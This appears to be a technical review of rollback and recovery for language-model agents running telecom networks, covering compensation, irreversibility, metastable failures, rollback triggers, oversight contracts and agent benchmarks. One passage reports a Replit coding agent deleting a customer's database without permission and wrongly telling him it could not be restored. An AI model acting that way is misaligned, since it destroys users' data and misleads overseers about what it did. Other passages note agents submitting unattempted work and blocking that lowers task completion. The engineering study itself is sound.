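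RAC and SagaLLM had similar success rates on customer-service tasks, where an agent could also succeed by handing the case to a person. RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, and SagaLLM in 97%, 98% and 100%. But in the telecom tasks, which involved problems such as faulty mobile data, RAC finished the work in 99% of runs and SagaLLM in only 2%. SagaLLM mostly handed the case over, which did no damage but left the problem unfixed. RAC used 176,000 tokens (units of text) per telecom task and SagaLLM used 100,000, so the efficiency advantage that Perera and colleagues report for RAC, 1.5 to 8 times on complex problems, does not extend to every task.

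These tests support the claim that fixed code should keep the record and control the order of recovery. They don't show that compensations from a language model are worse than those from a developer, because RAC used a model to find them in most of the tests. A separate version of RAC, with pairs that people had supplied, did equally well on both breakdown tasks, but the paper gives no such result for the flight task.

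RAC and Planarian also differ in how they handle an action when they can find no compensation for it. RAC treats the action as having no lasting effect, because returning an error would block harmless tools, such as one that prints text. Planarian blocks any change that it cannot compensate, which is safer for agents that change routers. If an agent put links to sleep with a command that has no listed counterpart, RAC would report a finished rollback while the links were still asleep.

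### When a compensation fails or runs twice

Korth and colleagues require every compensation to complete, but an agent cannot complete one on a router it cannot reach. Wang and colleagues point out that a compensation can fail like any other action. The agent may also run a compensation twice if the reply gets lost.

*UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover, measured what happens when a change succeeds but its confirmation is lost. In five tasks without protection against repeats, simply retrying duplicated the action in all 400 trials. In two payment tasks, retries duplicated the payment in 60% and 35% of trials, and idempotency keys raised the success rate by 60 and 35 percentage points. In a database task, a rule that forbids identical entries blocked every duplicate. The tests repeated ordinary actions, but retries can also duplicate compensating actions, such as a refund or a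 correction sent to a customer.

Restate advises developers to write compensations that have the same effect whether they run once or twice, and to handle the case where the thing to remove no longer exists. "Delete channel 12" meets both requirements if the tool treats a missing channel as a success.

Making a compensating action safe to repeat can conflict with protecting other agents' work. "Shrink the channel by 3 Gbit/s" preserves customer 8's share, but running it twice takes that share away. "Set the channel to 2 Gbit/s" is safe to repeat, but it erases any capacity that a third agent has added in the meantime. If the controller supports idempotency keys, a better choice is to shrink the channel by 3 Gbit/s and attach a key, so that the controller applies the reduction only once.

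The program that runs the compensations can also crash halfway through. To resume where it stopped, it needs a durable log, which survives the crash. Restate keeps such a log for both the original steps and the compensations. Chang and Geng would also store each operation's inputs, outputs and reasons, so that another program can compensate for the operation after the original agent is gone.

If repeated attempts fail, a person has to take over. In RAC's published procedure, the first compensation that fails ends the rollback, and the user receives an error. Stopping there makes sense when later compensations depend on the failed one. If the provisioning agent cannot withdraw the route via B, it should not delete the channel, because neighbouring routers may still send traffic over it. Unrelated compensations could safely continue, but RAC does not separate them from dependent ones. Whoever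 takes over needs a list of which steps the system has compensated, which are still outstanding and which have an unknown result.

### Classifying actions before allowing them

An operator can avoid some of these situations by asking how to compensate for an action before any agent takes it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that the rules governing agents classify actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable. An agent may take a non-compensable action only if a rule explicitly permits it. Permission for any other action with outside effects includes permission to compensate for it if the conditions that justified it cease to hold, so the agent does not have to seek new approval during an outage.

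In the network saga, reserving the channel would be compensable. Moving the customer would be partially compensable, since the agent can restore the route but not the lost packets. Tallam cites a sent email as an effect that nobody can reverse, although a quick correction might repair most of the harm. An operator would have to decide how much remaining harm puts an action in the strictest class.

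Other agents' actions can make a classification out of date. Reserving the channel was compensable at step 1, but once customer 8 was using it, the planned compensation would have caused an outage. Tallam concedes that compensation is hard when agents' actions interleave, because one agent may have to coordinate its rollback with the others. The paper adopts optimistic concurrency control to handle this but leaves the details open. Tallam has tested the part that applies the rules, but not the whole design with working agents.

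Optimistic control would help with only part of the problem. When the provisioning agent tried to delete the channel, the system could detect that the channel had changed since step 1 and refuse the deletion. Customer 8 would keep its service, but the unneeded 3 Gbit/s would stay reserved until a person or an agent worked out the smaller reduction.

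## Where rollback becomes impossible

Even a well-designed compensating action fails if no one can carry it out in time. Planning researchers traditionally call an action reversible if some sequence of later actions can restore the previous state, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *POLAR*. That definition does not specify who must carry out the sequence, with what, or how quickly.

Whether a network change can be reversed depends on who tries to reverse it, how much time they have, and what connection they can use. Suppose an agent's route change cuts off a hospital's router. The agent can send commands only through the network, so it cannot reverse the change. A technician with a laptop can, but needs two hours to get there. If the hospital has to send a scan within 30 minutes, the technician can't reverse the change in time either. A second connection to the router, over a mobile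 network, would let the agent reverse it in a minute.

A change is therefore irreversible for an actor if the actor cannot use the means available to it to restore the earlier state by a given deadline without doing more harm than the change did. This can happen in several ways, and each needs its own precautions.

### When nobody has kept the old value

Undoing a change requires the value it replaced. If an agent overwrites a list of 200 filter rules and no copy exists, someone has to work the rules out again.

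Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, contrasts overwriting with traditional bookkeeping, in which accountants never alter an entry. They annotate the mistake and add a correcting entry, so the books keep the whole history. Early computers did much the same, partly because writing a new tape was easier than rewriting the old one, but disks made it attractive to overwrite single values. A system can still keep the history by logging old values, or by storing every version of an item with the period in which it was valid. Storing versions lets anyone look up a setting as it was at 10:00, but even reading an item updates its record, which can mean more disk work.

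The simplest precaution is to move files to backup storage instead of deleting them, as STRATUS does, and to empty that storage only after, say, 30 days. This takes space and is unsuitable for personal data that the company must erase by law. It also doesn't prevent an outage, because a program that needs the file will fail until somebody moves it back.

This kind of loss is more likely when several agents work at once. Suppose a speed limit is 5 Gbit/s, and every agent saves the current value in the same backup file before changing it. Agent 1 saves 5 and sets the limit to 7. Agent 2 then saves 7, which overwrites the 5, and sets the limit to 9. Agent 2's change can still be reversed, but nobody has the value needed to reverse agent 1's. An agent doing cleanup can also delete something another program has just started using, as happened in the AWS outage of October 2025.

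More agents also fill a limited rollback history faster. NSO keeps 500 rollback files by default, so one agent making 50 commits a day fills the history in ten days, and ten such agents fill it in one day.

An agent may also be wrong about whether deleted data can be restored. In July 2025, a language-model coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database without permission and told him that nobody could restore it. Replit later restored it from checkpoints, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* The agent was working in software development, not on an operator's network. An operator should look for backups even if an agent says there are none.

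### Effects that have left the system

Gray sorts actions into three kinds. An unprotected action, such as writing a temporary file, does not need to be undone. A protected action, such as changing a database record, can and must be undone if its transaction fails. A real action, such as operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane wing, cannot be undone once it has happened.

Reversing an action on a network does not always undo its effects. Operators use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to. If an agent announces the wrong addresses, it can withdraw the announcement, but other networks may already have passed it on and sent traffic to the wrong place. If an agent posts a password and other confidential details in a chat, the operator can change the password, but anyone who read the message still knows the other details.

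A crash makes irreversible effects harder to handle. Suppose a provisioning agent saves a checkpoint at 10:00, promises a customer 2 Gbit/s by email at 10:05, and crashes at 10:06. After it is restored from the checkpoint, it has no record of the promise and may give the capacity to someone else. Elnozahy and colleagues describe this as the output commit problem. Before a system sends a message to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state it was in when it sent the message, whatever fails later.

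Before sending each email, the agent could save a new checkpoint or log the events since its last one, and it has to hold the email until the save finishes. Logging usually adds less overhead if the agent sends many emails.

With several agents, the wait is longer because every agent whose work contributed to the email must save its state before the email goes out. If the promise relied on a message from the traffic agent that 2 Gbit/s were free, the traffic agent must also be able to recover the state in which it sent that message. Otherwise, a crash could return it to a point before it offered the capacity.

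Solving the output commit problem keeps the system's records consistent with what it has sent, but it does not stop an agent from sending incorrect output.

### Holding outward actions until checks pass

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to catch a mistake before it becomes impossible to undo. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, a password that programs use. It summarises the logs, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to the engineers' chat. Each step is reasonable, but together they may leak the key.

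Cordon handles the task as one transaction:

1. It makes local changes in a private copy and puts outward actions, such as the chat message, in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each change or message came from.
2. Before anything takes effect, it checks all of this together against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy.
3. If the checks pass, it applies the changes and releases the messages. If they fail, it discards both.
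4. After a crash, unsent messages stay in the outbox. Cordon does not resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

The team built 45 risky workflows in areas such as coding, office work and incident response. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the action. Cordon stopped all 45 in time. In one workflow, a clean-up command stayed within its permitted folder but would have deleted an unusually large number of files.

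The result is strong evidence that checking a whole task catches risks that checking single steps misses. It is weaker evidence that this holds for unfamiliar risks, because the team built the workflows from five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address. None of the tests involved operating a network.

An outbox works better for emails than for route changes. An agent cannot find out whether neighbouring networks will accept an announcement until it has sent it. Holding back a route change during an outage also prolongs the outage. Cordon can check only what a tool declares, so it rejects tools that cannot describe their effects or records them as violations.

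Several agents can get round the outbox without meaning to, because Cordon's transaction covers only one delegated task. Suppose a traffic agent wrongly records that the path via B is faulty. The record is easy to correct until a second agent, working on a different task, reads it and emails 5,000 customers about the fault. The second agent's message passes its own checks because it matches the record. To prevent this, the operator would have to hold back messages that depend on another agent's unverified work, which would add delay.

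### Losing the way in

Sometimes the inverse of a change is known and harmless, but nobody can reach the device to apply it. A confirmed-commit timer protects a single router against this, but only if someone has turned it on and has not yet confirmed the change. Two large outages show what happens when operators lose access to their devices.

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the outage began during routine maintenance of its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity took down all its connections. A bug prevented the program that audits such commands from stopping it. Facebook declined to give Communications of the ACM further details.

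Other automation then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers withdraw their BGP announcements when they cannot reach the data centres, since this is a sign of an unhealthy connection. That rule makes sense when one location loses contact, but this time every location lost contact at once, so all the servers withdrew their announcements. They were still running, but no one on the internet could reach them.

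Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres remotely through the normal network or the out-of-band network, a separate connection for managing equipment. The loss of DNS had also broken many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where tight physical security and tamper-resistant hardware slowed them. After restoring the backbone, they brought services back gradually because a surge of traffic could have caused new crashes. Power use had also fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and a sudden rise could have endangered electrical equipment.

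Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, measured the Facebook outage at Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS service. The name facebook.com stopped working at about 15:50 UTC and returned at 21:20, five and a half hours later. ThousandEyes' *Facebook Outage Analysis* puts the outage at more than seven hours, probably because the services took longer to return than the name did.

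The Canadian operator Rogers had an even longer outage on 8 July 2022, which affected more than 12 million customers. Canada's telecom regulator published an independent investigation, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July 2022 Outage* (2024). While tidying up some routers' configuration, staff had deleted a filter that limited which routes those routers passed on. The routers then flooded the network's core routers, which had no limit on how many routes they would accept. The core routers crashed, cutting off mobile, home internet and business services.

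| Time since the deletion | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Rogers deletes the filter at 4:43 a.m. |
| 0:02 | Core equipment begins to fail |
| About 2 hours | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 3:56 | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 9-1-1 emergency network |
| Almost 5 hours | Rogers sends other operators' SIM cards to remote sites so that staff can communicate |
| About 14 hours | Engineers identify the cause |
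| 15:49 | Some subscribers have service again |
| 26:17 | The outage ends |

When Rogers' core network crashed, engineers could not reach the routers or read their error logs because the management network ran over the same core. The operations centre had no backup connection, and most employees used phones on the Rogers network. Rogers had made several configuration changes in the same maintenance window, so it was hard to decide which one to roll back. Technicians first focused on the core routers, but the fault came from the routers feeding them.

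After finding the cause, Rogers restored the network region by region and limited how quickly phones could register, to avoid overloading it again. But restoring service could not undo the failed emergency calls. Many customers had been unable to call 9-1-1 during the outage. The radio masts were still working, so many phones did not switch to another operator for emergency calls.

None of these outages, including the one at AWS, involved language-model agents. They show how conventional automation and human changes can block recovery, and agents using the same networks could block it in the same way.

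Separate management access is the main precaution. Rogers has since built a physically and logically separate management network and bought backup connections from other companies. These measures cost money and give attackers another possible way in. An out-of-band connection can also fail together with the main network, as Facebook's did. An operator can test for shared weaknesses by switching off the main network in a drill and checking that engineers can still log in.

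An automatic rollback timer is cheaper, but Rogers had not set one up on the routers involved. Xona Partners are unsure whether a timer would have helped with the routers that caused the flood.

Several agents can cut off management access even if each of them tries to preserve it. One agent may shut down the main management link while another shuts down its backup, as with the two switches in the Statesman example. Each agent that changes something in the same hour also gives operators another possible cause to investigate, as the extra changes did at Rogers. A language-model agent whose model runs in a distant data centre stops working when it loses its connection, which is also when the operator needs it.

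### Overload that outlasts its trigger

A network can stay broken even after someone reverses the change that broke it. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. A temporary trigger overloads the system, and the system's reaction then sustains the overload.

Suppose a controller can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Its queue holds 5,000 requests, and it drops any that arrive when the queue is full. A client that gets no answer within two seconds resends its request, up to three times. The controller handles each repeat as a new request.

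A bad setting now stalls the controller for ten seconds, and the queue fills up. The operator rolls the setting back, and the controller runs at full speed again. But a request that joins the queue now waits five seconds behind 5,000 others, and by then the client has stopped waiting for that attempt. Every request therefore goes out four times:

| Situation | New requests per second | Attempts per request | Total load per second | Result |
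|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stall | 800 | 1 | 800 | The controller keeps up |
| After the rollback | 800 | 4 | 3,200 | The queue stays full |
| With most new requests blocked | 200 | 4 | 800 | The queue shrinks |
| Once the queue is short | 800 | 1 | 800 | The controller keeps up |

After the rollback, the configuration matches the known good one, but almost every answer arrives too late. With no setting left to restore, the operator has to shed load (turn requests away) until fewer than 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 new ones arrive per second.

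If the operator admits only 200 new requests a second, the older requests use up their retries after six seconds, and the queue then shrinks by 200 requests a second. After another 15 seconds the queue is down to 2,000 requests, so a new request is answered within two seconds and the client does not retry it. The operator can then readmit the other 600 requests a second, preferably in steps.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports. The outages lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours. Retries sustained more than half of them, and engineers shed load directly in over 55%. The reports often lack detail, so the team had to judge which failures were metastable.

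Shedding load is not always enough. During a load test at Twitter, a growing queue filled the servers' memory, and the servers then spent so much time clearing memory that the queue grew further. Engineers cut the load to more than 20% below its pre-test level, but the share of successful requests kept falling until they restarted the service. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes a common classification that separates failures sustained by extra load, such as retries, from failures sustained by reduced capacity, like the one at Twitter.

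Repair commands can also get stuck. Health checks and configuration updates are often requests that wait for a reply, and *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) notes that retry storms are a common cause of outages in systems that work this way. This gives operators another reason to reserve separate capacity for management commands.

Retries can multiply the load from simultaneous agents. If an agent tries a failing action three times, and the tool beneath it makes four attempts each time, the controller receives 3 × 4 = 12 requests. Ten agents investigating the same fault would send 120 requests, compared with ten on a healthy network.

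Agents that save money or energy can also remove the spare capacity that would have absorbed the trigger. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service accept 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Operators choose to run systems this way because it is efficient.

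Finally, one agent can defeat another's recovery. If a traffic agent blocks requests so that a queue can drain, a service agent may detect the blocked customers and let them back in too early. One program should control readmission, and the others should have to wait for it. Some customers then lose service for longer, and somebody has to decide in advance which ones. Emergency calls should be exempt.

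### When others have built on the change

Sometimes reversal is technically possible but does more harm than leaving the mistake in place. Suppose an agent assigns a block of network addresses to the wrong office at 9 a.m. At first, one command can correct this. By evening, 300 devices are using the addresses, and each would lose its connection for five minutes if its address changed. Reversal would now cause a total of 1,500 minutes of lost connections, while keeping the assignment means only that the other office needs a different block, so the operator will probably keep it.

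Gray describes an early proposal to track everything that depends on each value, so that a correction could spread to all later transactions that had used the wrong value. The bookkeeping and expected poor performance discouraged most people who looked at it. Gray also cites a result that dependency information grows exponentially. Recording dependencies for a few important settings is more realistic than recording them all.

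Simultaneous agents make the biggest difference here because they build on each other's changes quickly. Ten agents that each finish a task every five minutes complete 120 tasks an hour. If one task in ten relies on a faulty address block, 12 tasks depend on the mistake after an hour, not counting any work that depends on those 12. If only one agent may write until someone has checked the change, no tasks depend on the mistake.

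An operator can slow this down by marking the address block as provisional until it passes its tests, as with the new channel in the network saga. But this means waiting for the tests, which may miss the mistake, and some agents may ignore the mark.

### Approval before the point of no return

Many irreversible situations arise only at the last step of a sequence. Suppose an operator replaces a router by installing a new one, copying the settings, moving the traffic and finally wiping the old router. The traffic can go back until the old router is wiped, so the best time to ask for approval is just before that step, once the new router has carried real traffic. For the address block, the equivalent moment is before other agents are allowed to use it, because after that the reversal gets harder even if the first agent does nothing more.

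The need for approval should depend on what the next step could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Rogers deleted the route filter in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade. It had rated the first phase as high risk, but its software lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded, and by the sixth it was low. Staff therefore needed neither laboratory tests nor senior approval, even though the earlier successes did not make deleting the filter safe.

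*POLAR* automates part of this judgement. People first describe how reversible each of an agent's tools is. An action with an exact inverse scores up to 1, one that can be compensated for with some loss scores less, and one that uses something up or has an outside effect scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its least reversible step, so a single irreversible step gives the whole sequence a score of 0. *POLAR* blocks an action if it finds no complete way to undo it or if the score is below 0.80.

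Blocking can keep agents from completing their tasks. Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and field. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on airline tasks, but the strongest model did worse in all three fields, and its score in the shop fell from 0.383 to 0.173. The scores measure completed tasks and not prevented harm, so they capture the drawbacks of blocking better than its benefits. *POLAR* can also ask the user for confirmation instead of blocking, but Kang and colleagues give no comparative results for that version.

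Whoever approves a step should see more than the agent's request. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed question-answering and programming runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An independent reviewer with access to the whole record might therefore often find such evidence.

With several agents, the approver also needs to know what the other agents are about to do. Wiping the old router is safe only if none of them plans to send traffic back to it. Xona Partners advises operators to limit the number of changes in one maintenance window, which makes the changes easier to check and, if necessary, roll back. Limiting agents in this way gives up some of the speed that was the reason for running them in parallel.

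## Deciding when to roll back, and how well agents do it

An operator who can still roll back must decide whether to do so. Rolling back can interrupt healthy services and undo other agents' work, while waiting can prolong an outage. One way to decide is to compare the expected harm of each option.

### Waiting, rolling back or repairing forward

Suppose the traffic agent changes a route, and three minutes later a monitor reports slow connections for 600 customers. Either the change is to blame, in which case the trouble lasts until someone corrects it, or a passing disturbance is slowing the connections and will end by itself in five minutes. The operator has three choices:

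- Wait ten minutes, then roll back if the trouble persists.
- Roll back now. This takes two minutes and disconnects 1,000 customers for one minute.
- Let an agent repair the network forward. This takes eight minutes and works half the time, and if it fails the operator rolls back. The repair also has a 5% chance of causing a new fault that costs 10,000 customer-minutes.

If p is the probability that the change is to blame, the expected harm of a choice is:

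p × (harm if the change is to blame) + (1 − p) × (harm if it is not)

With invented but plausible figures, the harm in customer-minutes is:

| Choice | Change to blame | Passing disturbance | Expected if p = 60% | Expected if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8,200 | 3,000 | 6,120 | 3,520 |
| Roll back now | 2,200 | 4,000 | 2,920 | 3,820 |
| Repair forward | 6,400 | 3,500 | 5,240 | 3,790 |

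For example, if the change is to blame and the operator waits, 600 customers have slow connections for 12 minutes and the rollback then adds 1,000 customer-minutes of disruption, for a total of 600 × 12 + 1,000 = 8,200. Rolling back at once is better than waiting when p, the probability that the change is to blame, exceeds one in seven. The operator does not need to be sure of the cause, because a needless rollback disrupts customers much less here than a late one.

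Other agents' work can change which option is best. Suppose a provisioning agent has connected 80 customers since the last checkpoint, and a rollback would cut them off for an hour. That adds 4,800 customer-minutes to every rollback. At p = 60%, the expected loss is then 7,720 customer-minutes for rolling back now, 9,000 for waiting and 6,680 for repairing forward, so repair becomes the best choice. Undoing only the route change would be better still, if somebody can quickly confirm that nothing else depends on it. The expected loss from waiting also rises if another agent is about to take an irreversible step.

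### Triggers and false alarms

Operators rarely have time to work out such a table during a fault, so they set triggers in advance. A trigger is a condition, such as packet loss above 1%, that starts a rollback if it occurs during the observation window, a fixed period after the change.

A sensitive trigger causes false alarms. Suppose that packet loss exceeds 1% by chance in 2% of minutes, and that a program checks it once a minute for 30 minutes after each change. A trigger that reacts to a single high reading would roll back about 45% of harmless changes (1 − 0.98³⁰). If the trigger requires three high readings in a row, the share falls to about 0.02%, but a real fault does harm for two more minutes before the rollback.

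That calculation assumes that each minute is independent of the last, but real disturbances often last several minutes. When testing agents that repair cloud services, Clark and colleagues injected harmless two-minute disturbances. A trigger that needs three high readings would ignore most disturbances of that length, but one that needs two would react to many.

If ten agents have each made a change and all watch the same measurement, one false alarm can make them all roll back at once. The network then goes through ten sudden changes even though there was no fault.

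The length of the window involves a similar trade-off. A ten-minute window misses a route that overloads at the evening peak. A day-long window would catch it, but by then other agents may have built on the change, and many other changes will be possible causes of the overload.

### Finding the change that caused the fault

If agents make 12 changes an hour to one part of a network and each change has a ten-minute window, two windows are open at any moment on average. If packet loss rises while two are open, either change could be the cause. An operator could prevent windows from overlapping, but this would limit that part of the network to six changes an hour.

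Suppose three changes are equally likely to be at fault, and the operator reverses them one at a time. Finding the faulty one takes two reversals on average, one of them of a harmless change, and the operator has to wait after each to see whether it helped. This method also assumes that only one change is at fault, but the trouble between A and D came from a combination of three changes.

Agents struggle with this kind of diagnosis. Clark and colleagues tested STRATUS and two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 90 problems in live clusters, each with and without harmless disturbances. The disturbances lowered the share of correct diagnoses for every combination of agent and model. Claude Code's share fell from 72.6% to 62.6%, and Codex's from 70.0% to 59.3%. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause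 but ignored it because it was unrelated to the anomaly they were pursuing.

The same habit could make an agent roll back the wrong change. In one problem, a disk sometimes failed to return data, but STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application's code in every run, and rolling back the application would not have repaired the disk.

Agents sometimes recover from a failure even after a wrong diagnosis. Depending on the agent and model, repairs succeeded in 68–89% of runs with a correct diagnosis and in 22–62% of runs with a wrong one. Some agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied a remedy that happened to work. Others noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. The possibility of recovering without a correct diagnosis is one of the main arguments for rollback, which can end an outage before anyone understands the cause.

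With Claude Sonnet 4.6, disturbances also cut STRATUS's repair rate from 78.5% to 61.1% but barely changed Claude Code's. The disturbances may have distorted the severity scores that STRATUS compares, though Clark and colleagues did not test this.

### Two rollback rules that reverse each other

Even with accurate triggers, two agents can undo each other's rollbacks if they treat different states as good. Suppose a traffic agent and an energy agent may both change the routes and power settings between A and D. When packet loss exceeds 1%, the traffic agent restores its last checkpoint, in which the links via B are awake and carry half the traffic. When power use exceeds a target, the energy agent restores its own last checkpoint, in which the links via B are asleep and all the traffic runs via C.

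| Time | State of the network | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | B asleep, packet loss via C | Traffic agent restores its checkpoint |
| 10:05 | B awake, no loss, power above target | Energy agent restores its checkpoint |
| 10:10 | B asleep, packet loss via C | Traffic agent restores its checkpoint |

The agents can keep reversing each other indefinitely. Each rollback works as intended, because the measurement that triggered it returns to normal. One reversal every five minutes adds up to 288 a day, and each may cause packet loss. AWS's health checks caused a similar cycle during the October 2025 outage.

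There may be a state that satisfies both agents, such as one with only half of the links via B awake. Neither agent will find it by rollback, which only restores recorded states. The operator has to stop the cycle, then either look for a new state or change one of the targets.

A single recovery authority is the one program or person allowed to order rollbacks, which agents can only request. It keeps a record of recent rollbacks, so it can refuse to restore a state that another agent has just had to leave. It can also check a proposed state against both agents' requirements.

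The main drawback is that the authority is a single point of failure. If it is available 99.9% of the time, nobody can order a rollback for almost nine hours a year, and those hours may well fall during an outage that has also cut off the authority. A wrong decision also affects the whole network. Running several copies of it protects against the loss of one but, as the AWS outage showed, not against a fault in the data they share. Timers on individual routers are a useful backup because they can reverse a change without the authority, although they must report each reversal to it afterwards.

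While one agent recovers the network, a freeze lets all the others read but not write. The energy agent then cannot reverse the traffic agent's rollback, and the operator can measure the rollback's effect without interference. But if nobody resolves the agents' disagreement during the freeze, they will start reversing each other's changes again as soon as it ends.

A freeze also delays useful work. If ten agents normally complete 120 tasks an hour, a 20-minute freeze leaves 40 tasks waiting, and releasing them all at once could overload the network again. A freeze therefore needs an expiry time in case the program that ordered it crashes. It also needs exceptions for urgent changes, such as moving traffic away from a failed link.

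**A waiting period** prevents any agent from reversing the same settings again for a set time after a reversal. This ends the cycle if the second alarm was temporary, for example because links use extra power while they wake up. If the two targets are incompatible, a fixed wait only slows the cycle, and a 30-minute wait still allows 48 reversals a day. Doubling the wait each time, starting at five minutes, reduces this to eight on the first day. Calling a person after the second reversal stops the cycle.

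However, a bad reversal stays in place until the wait is over. If it slows connections for 600 customers, a 30-minute wait results in 18,000 customer-minutes of slow service. A shorter wait reduces that total but may end before the network has settled.

### Fixed rules, agents or people

These safeguards don't settle who should decide whether to roll back. One position is that fixed rules outside the language model should decide. In STRATUS, for example, ordinary code compares the severity scores. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues likewise argue for technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents, and include rollbacks among the ways to remedy harmful actions.

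Bilal and colleagues set out such rules in an operational assurance contract, which ties an agent's authority to the evidence and safeguards it needs. They distinguish four levels of authority: an assistant that only reads, an analyst that diagnoses, a planner that can make limited changes, and a closed-loop controller that acts continuously. The contract for level k has five parts:

Cₖ = (Tₖ, Rₖ, Gₖ, Uₖ, Bₖ)

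| Part | What it specifies | Possible terms for an energy agent |
|---|---|---|
| T | Permitted tools | Read link loads; put links at listed sites to sleep or wake them |
| R | Required evidence | Load below 5% for the last 30 minutes |
| G | Checks that the agent cannot bypass | Either path can take over from the other |
| U | Rollout, rollback and audit | One link at a time; wake it if loss exceeds 1% within ten minutes; log every step |
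| B | Budgets for cost, time, uncertainty and risk | At most four changes an hour |

A closed-loop controller has the strictest contract. It may act only within a narrow range, and its rollback must be automatic. Bilal and colleagues also want explicit rules for when to stop, such as when evidence is missing, a check fails, observations keep contradicting each other or the budget runs out. After stopping, the system rolls back or hands the problem to a person.

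They also give a formula for the risk of a change Δ:

Risk(Δ) = α × Blast(Δ) + β × Novelty(Δ) + γ × (1 − Coverage(Δ))

Blast estimates how much of the network the change could affect, Novelty measures how far the change departs from those known to be safe, and Coverage measures how thoroughly tests exercise the settings the change touches. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ. An agent may act alone only if the risk is below the limit for its level, so it can do less on its own where test coverage is low.

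The contract is a proposal that nobody has evaluated as a whole, and Bilal and colleagues leave it to implementers to specify what happens when several agents act at once. This gap is serious because the traffic and energy agents could each comply with their own contract and still keep reversing each other's changes. One remedy would be a shared budget that counts every reversal of a setting, whichever agent made it.

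Agents can be better placed than a fixed threshold to decide when to roll back because they can take account of circumstances. An agent might read in a maintenance calendar that technicians are testing a line, and conclude that the losses will end in two minutes. But Clark and colleagues found that agents often settle on the first plausible explanation, and a mistaken rollback can itself do harm.

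People can weigh matters that the rules leave out, such as a hospital's need for a connection that evening, but they are slow. If an engineer takes ten minutes to respond, 600 slow connections add up to 6,000 customer-minutes, about twice the expected loss from rolling back immediately in the first example. To help people judge a change, Bilal and colleagues propose showing them the exact change, its preconditions, the completed checks, the trial plan, the rollback triggers and links to the evidence, instead of a transcript of the agent's conversation.

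One way to divide the work is by how urgent each action is and how easily it can be reversed. Fixed rules suit rollbacks that are urgent, well tested and easy to reverse. Agents can investigate and propose repairs, which other software then checks. A person should make the decision if a rollback would remove other agents' work, if the next step is irreversible, or if two agents have already reversed each other's changes.

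### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

Annex III of the EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. This does not cover every network agent. The Act's recitals give fire alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component, so an agent that only saves energy or balances traffic may not count as one. The classification depends more on the agent's intended purpose than on whether it uses a language model.

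These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, according to the National Law Review. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date.

Article 14 does not prescribe a method of rollback, and a stop button does not undo an agent's changes. If an engineer stops the energy agent, the links it has put to sleep stay asleep. Stopping an agent halfway through a change could also leave one router with new settings and the next with old ones. To reach a safe state, the operator needs a tested way to complete or reverse unfinished changes and must know which other agents will react.

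### How well agents repair network configurations

The choice between rollback and forward repair depends partly on how often agents' repairs work. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on emulated networks running real router software. It used 480 tasks, made by varying the addresses and other details in 96 templates. In each task, an agent had up to 20 turns to read configurations, change them and check the result. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved.

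The team ran four models, each with and without an extended reasoning mode, which gave 480 × 8 = 3,840 runs. The share of tasks that passed every test was:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 73.8% |

The strongest model did worse with extended reasoning partly because it sometimes submitted the task without attempting any configuration. This happened in 7.9% of extended-reasoning runs, typically after an error message about the format of its commands. On a live network, an operator would need a rule that treats such a submission as a failed repair.

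Partial success was common. The best setting passed 96.1% of individual tests on average but completed only 85.2% of tasks, and a network that meets most of its requirements may still be down for some customers. The tests could also miss side effects elsewhere, because they checked only for unwanted behaviour that the task explicitly prohibited.

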